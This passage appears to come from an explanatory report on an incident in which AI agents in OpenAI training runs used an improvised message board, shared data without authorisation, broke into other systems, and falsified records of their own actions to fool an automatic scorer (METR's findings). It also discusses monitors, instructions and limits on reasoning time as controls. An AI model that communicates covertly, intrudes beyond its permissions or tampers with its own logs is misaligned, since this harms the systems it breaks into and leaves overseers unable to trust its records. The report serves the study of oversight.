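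Communication between agents developed similarly. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes some of them generalised this to channels it had not provided. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to use the message board, and OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers get. This is evidence for putting firm limits on how long a component works. It doesn't show that a small budget makes an agent safe, since the agents with more time also had more chances to find the board.

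Instructions also made a difference. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that it uses in its products, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary tests, the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. However, OpenAI designed these tests after it knew what had gone wrong, and the starting rate is unknown, so it is unclear how many failures would remain after a 100-fold reduction. Among tens of thousands of agents, even a rate of one in a thousand would leave dozens that would break in.

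A reviewer also needs accurate records. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying some entries. All the successful cases that METR found were small tests. In the reasoning it saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, never a person, so this is not evidence that they were trying to escape human control. But a monitor that relied on the same records could have been fooled.

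OpenAI had several warnings before the July attack. Agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier round of ExploitGym in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. Incident responders did not realise how significant the communication was, and OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity behind the attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.
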